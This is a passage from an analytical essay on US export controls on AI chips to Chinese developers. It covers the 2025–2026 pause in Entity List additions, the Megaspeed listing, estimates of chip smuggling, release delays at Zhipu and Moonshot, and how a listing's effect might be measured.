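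The argument also assumes that restrictions apply by name, which is not true of the headquarters controls.

### What a new company has to bring

Renting a large cluster costs far more than registering a company. Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba subsidiary that BIS listed in November 2026, had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in South-East Asia, according to a person quoted by The Business Times. It took some of their assets as security. The same person said such prepayments were common. If so, engineers who have just left a listed developer would struggle to rent at a similar scale, because they would have neither the money nor a payment history.

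Megaspeed is the best counterexample. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, quotes a press investigation that found this little-known company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 processors. The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner. An obscure company can therefore operate on a very large scale if it has a richer backer. This weakens the argument from scale but doesn't restore the sceptic's argument, because a backer that can prepay billions is usually a well-known company with other business to lose.

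Large orders also give suppliers a reason to inspect customers' sites. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than the import records showed. The rest may have been in storage or on the way to another site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In another case, a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia to check the installation. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled, so the visit apparently did not prevent the smuggling.

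### The pause in listings

A June 2026 Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times as *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), strongly supports the sceptic's second premise. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the listings. BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Adds 26 Entities, Mostly In China, To The Entity List* reports that BIS listed 26 companies and three addresses that month over supplies to Iran and its proxies. Philip Luck of the think tank CSIS called the gap since then the longest in more than a decade.

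A State Department official alleged in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and had tried to obtain advanced chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. Reuters could not reach DeepSeek for comment.

Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. The committee already had the companies' names, so better methods of finding successors would not have shortened the delay. BIS did not directly answer questions about the gap, but said it used the Entity List and other tools every day.

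While the pause lasted, DeepSeek did not need a successor to escape a listing. It still could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips without a licence, because of where it is headquartered. A listing could have made BIS likely to refuse that licence, and could have extended the licence requirement to everything under the export regulations. In October 2026 the US government excluded DeepSeek's products from federal procurement, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), but that does not restrict what DeepSeek can buy.

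The pause ended on 23 November 2026, after about 13 months, when BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, but not DeepSeek. BIS listed Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata, and several related companies on the same day, whereas it had listed Inspur's subsidiaries two years after Inspur. It also gave "7Road International" as an alias in two of the entries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), so a supplier searching for that name should now find Megaspeed. But BIS acted during a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, and ten days after the Treasury Secretary publicly complained about the delay. One batch of listings in those circumstances is poor evidence that BIS has resumed regular listing.

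Commentators also disagree about how much the Megaspeed listing will do. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that it would have essentially no effect on the company's chip purchases, because BIS left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends an entry to many foreign-made goods, and most of Nvidia's chips are made at a factory in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware counters in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that a separate rule already puts advanced chips under US control wherever they are made, and that the listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence. That seems right for the most advanced chips, though the omission may matter for weaker ones.

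Malaysia's government will tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. This may do more than the listing, which doesn't cover services.

### Are Chinese developers slowing down?

In late November 2026, Reuters reported signs that restrictions affect when developers release their models, in a story The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Restrictions should have no such effect if they only lead companies to change their names.

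Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. Two people confirmed the delay. One attributed it partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation and said the new rule on foreign data centres could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The delay seems fairly well supported, but the explanation for it depends on one anonymous person. The explanation is plausible, since Anthropic had just reported a sharp fall in the data that distillers were getting. But large models are often late for ordinary engineering reasons, and an insider may prefer to blame a foreign government or a rival. The data centre rule can hardly explain the missed date, because it had been in force for only a week, and its effect on GLM-5.5 is a forecast. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets it match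 models roughly three to four times its size. If that is true, the flagship's delay may harm Zhipu less than it seems to.

A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas computing could stretch the company's usual six months between major releases to 12 or more. Moonshot has kept to that six-month interval recently, releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The person estimated that K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027. This is a worst case, because BIS can still grant licences and Moonshot may be able to split its rentals among unconnected sites.

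Moonshot also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre after BIS announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, which cited two sources. Moonshot declined to comment. This decision is easier to connect to the rule because the timing fits and the rule covers Moonshot, which is headquartered in Beijing. If Moonshot could easily replace itself with a new company, it might have had that company sign the contract. It may still try, as the rule was only days old.

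Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the two kinds of restriction affect different stages of development. Safeguards against distillation slow post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, so they affect intermediate releases first. Limits on rented computing affect pretraining, the long initial training run for a new flagship model. If Chan is right, the effects of the data centre rule should appear mostly in 2027.

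### Other places to get computing power

A developer that loses one supplier can look for another under its own name. Moonshot discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in European data centres, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report with four anonymous sources. None of the sources knew of a completed deal. The talks preceded the November rule, which covers data centres anywhere in the world. If the chips were B200s, 8,000 would be 24 times the rule's threshold. Renting on that scale in Europe therefore now requires an operator that gets a licence or is willing to ignore American law.

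*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal for 32 servers containing chips that the United States bars from China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, which would be useful for experiments or for serving customers but is far fewer than Moonshot wanted in Europe.

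Chinese chips are a lawful alternative, though a limited one for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need beside them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

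Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their work to Huawei's chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the shift to Chinese chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. This possibility is a more serious objection to the restrictions than the ease of replacing companies, because a developer that no longer needs American chips has no reason to hide its identity to get them.

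### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best indication of how much front companies can obtain, since nearly all the known cases involved middlemen. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, with more weight on the first. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists alleged had left lawful supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000 chips. For the second, it estimated the number of sellers in the Chinese market and how many chips each sold, which gave 700,000.

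The allegations total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, account for about 252,000 of these, or nearly 90%. Neither has led to a reported conviction, and Megaspeed has not been charged. Epoch AI therefore includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

The detection rate matters just as much. If investigators find 80 per cent of smuggled chips, 100,000 proven cases imply a total of 125,000, but if they find 10 per cent, the total is a million. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25 per cent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often as tax evaders.

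The newsletter ChinaTalk reached a similar total of 452,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. But ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used part of that estimate's method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

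Even the middle estimate would mean that restrictions have leaked badly, though they may still have had some effect. Epoch AI also estimates that only about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, against 72 per cent in the United States, but China's share without controls is unknown.

Chinese companies have less need to buy chips through front companies if they can get US licences. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved licences for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional committee data reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. If most of these chips were H200s, which match the H100 in processing performance, and suppliers delivered them all, they would have given China more computing power than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all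 the chips smuggled through 2025.

### Delay, higher cost and denial

Whether the restrictions work depends on what they are meant to achieve. The goal may be to keep a developer from ever getting the chips or models, to raise the price it pays for them, or to delay its access.

| Measure | Evidence from Chinese developers | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Zhipu's flagship is late, and Moonshot may need a year or more between releases | One anonymous person gives the cause at Zhipu, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast |
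| Higher cost | Moonshot faced upfront payments 30 to 50 per cent above those of other customers, and smuggled servers may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price | A larger upfront payment may not raise the total price |
| Denial | Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal | China receives large numbers of chips through smuggling and under licence |

The sceptic is right that restrictions do not cut developers off completely. Zhipu and Moonshot still produce models, and a restricted developer with enough money can probably get some advanced chips.

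The evidence on cost, by contrast, suggests that restrictions can hinder developers. Even before the November rule existed, data centre operators and their lenders wanted larger upfront payments from Moonshot in case the United States later banned such rentals. A successor that hid its origins might avoid the surcharge, but a new company with no credit history could face one too. Cost also matters more to Chinese developers than to their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

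A six-month delay helps only if someone uses the time, for example to fix security weaknesses that a stronger model could exploit. It also helps less if the developer can catch up in one step by distilling the next American model. Reuters' source said that Moonshot had begun using models from Google and Meta instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's because it found the latter harder to distil.

### How to measure the effect of a listing

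Zhipu and Moonshot face several restrictions at once, so researchers cannot use their timetables to isolate the effect of any one restriction. The pause in listings allows a better comparison. The committee approved more than 100 companies for listing, but BIS then left them off the list, apparently for trade policy reasons. Researchers could compare these companies with similar ones that BIS listed in March 2025.

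Suppose the average time between releases rose from six months to nine for the listed developers, and from six to eight for the approved but unlisted ones. The listing would then account for about one month of the three-month slowdown, and causes that affected both groups, such as the headquarters control, would account for the other two. Only a few of the approved names are public, so the government would have to release the others or do the study itself.

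A study of a listing's effects would need to follow the company's engineers and products, and count any successor's output together with the old company's. A researcher who followed only Sugon after its listing would record a large loss of staff and might attribute it to the listing, even though many of those people were still building servers at Nettrix. A study that ignored successors would find the largest effects where evasion had worked best.

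### Costs, retaliation and bargaining

Restrictions meant to cover every successor also affect companies with no connection to a restricted developer. The Financial Times reported that after the November rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. A Malaysian data centre that serves only local banks would lose its supply of Nvidia servers, at least until someone obtains a licence.

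China could retaliate. When BIS listed 80 companies and organisations in March 2025, China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" to defend Chinese firms, according to Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*. The threat is credible because American defence, car and chip companies need Chinese rare earth minerals. Suspending the 50 per cent rule helped to keep those minerals flowing.

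China's broader objection is that the United States stretches national security to hold back Chinese companies. In June 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman accused it of abusing export controls to "contain and suppress Chinese enterprises", as NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Spared For Now* reported. The pause in listings gives this objection some force, because a trade truce does not make a dangerous company any safer. But the objection does not show that the committee was wrong about the companies, since it may have had good security reasons to approve listings that were then withheld for diplomatic reasons.

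Using restrictions as bargaining chips also makes them less effective while they are in force. An American supplier may know all about DeepSeek but may never have heard of a small trading company that the committee approved for listing, and an unpublished listing can't help it recognise that company as a front. One of Reuters' sources considered the lesser-known names more important to publish for this reason. Data centres have to spend money on careful customer checks every year, even though the rule that requires them may not survive the next round of trade talks.
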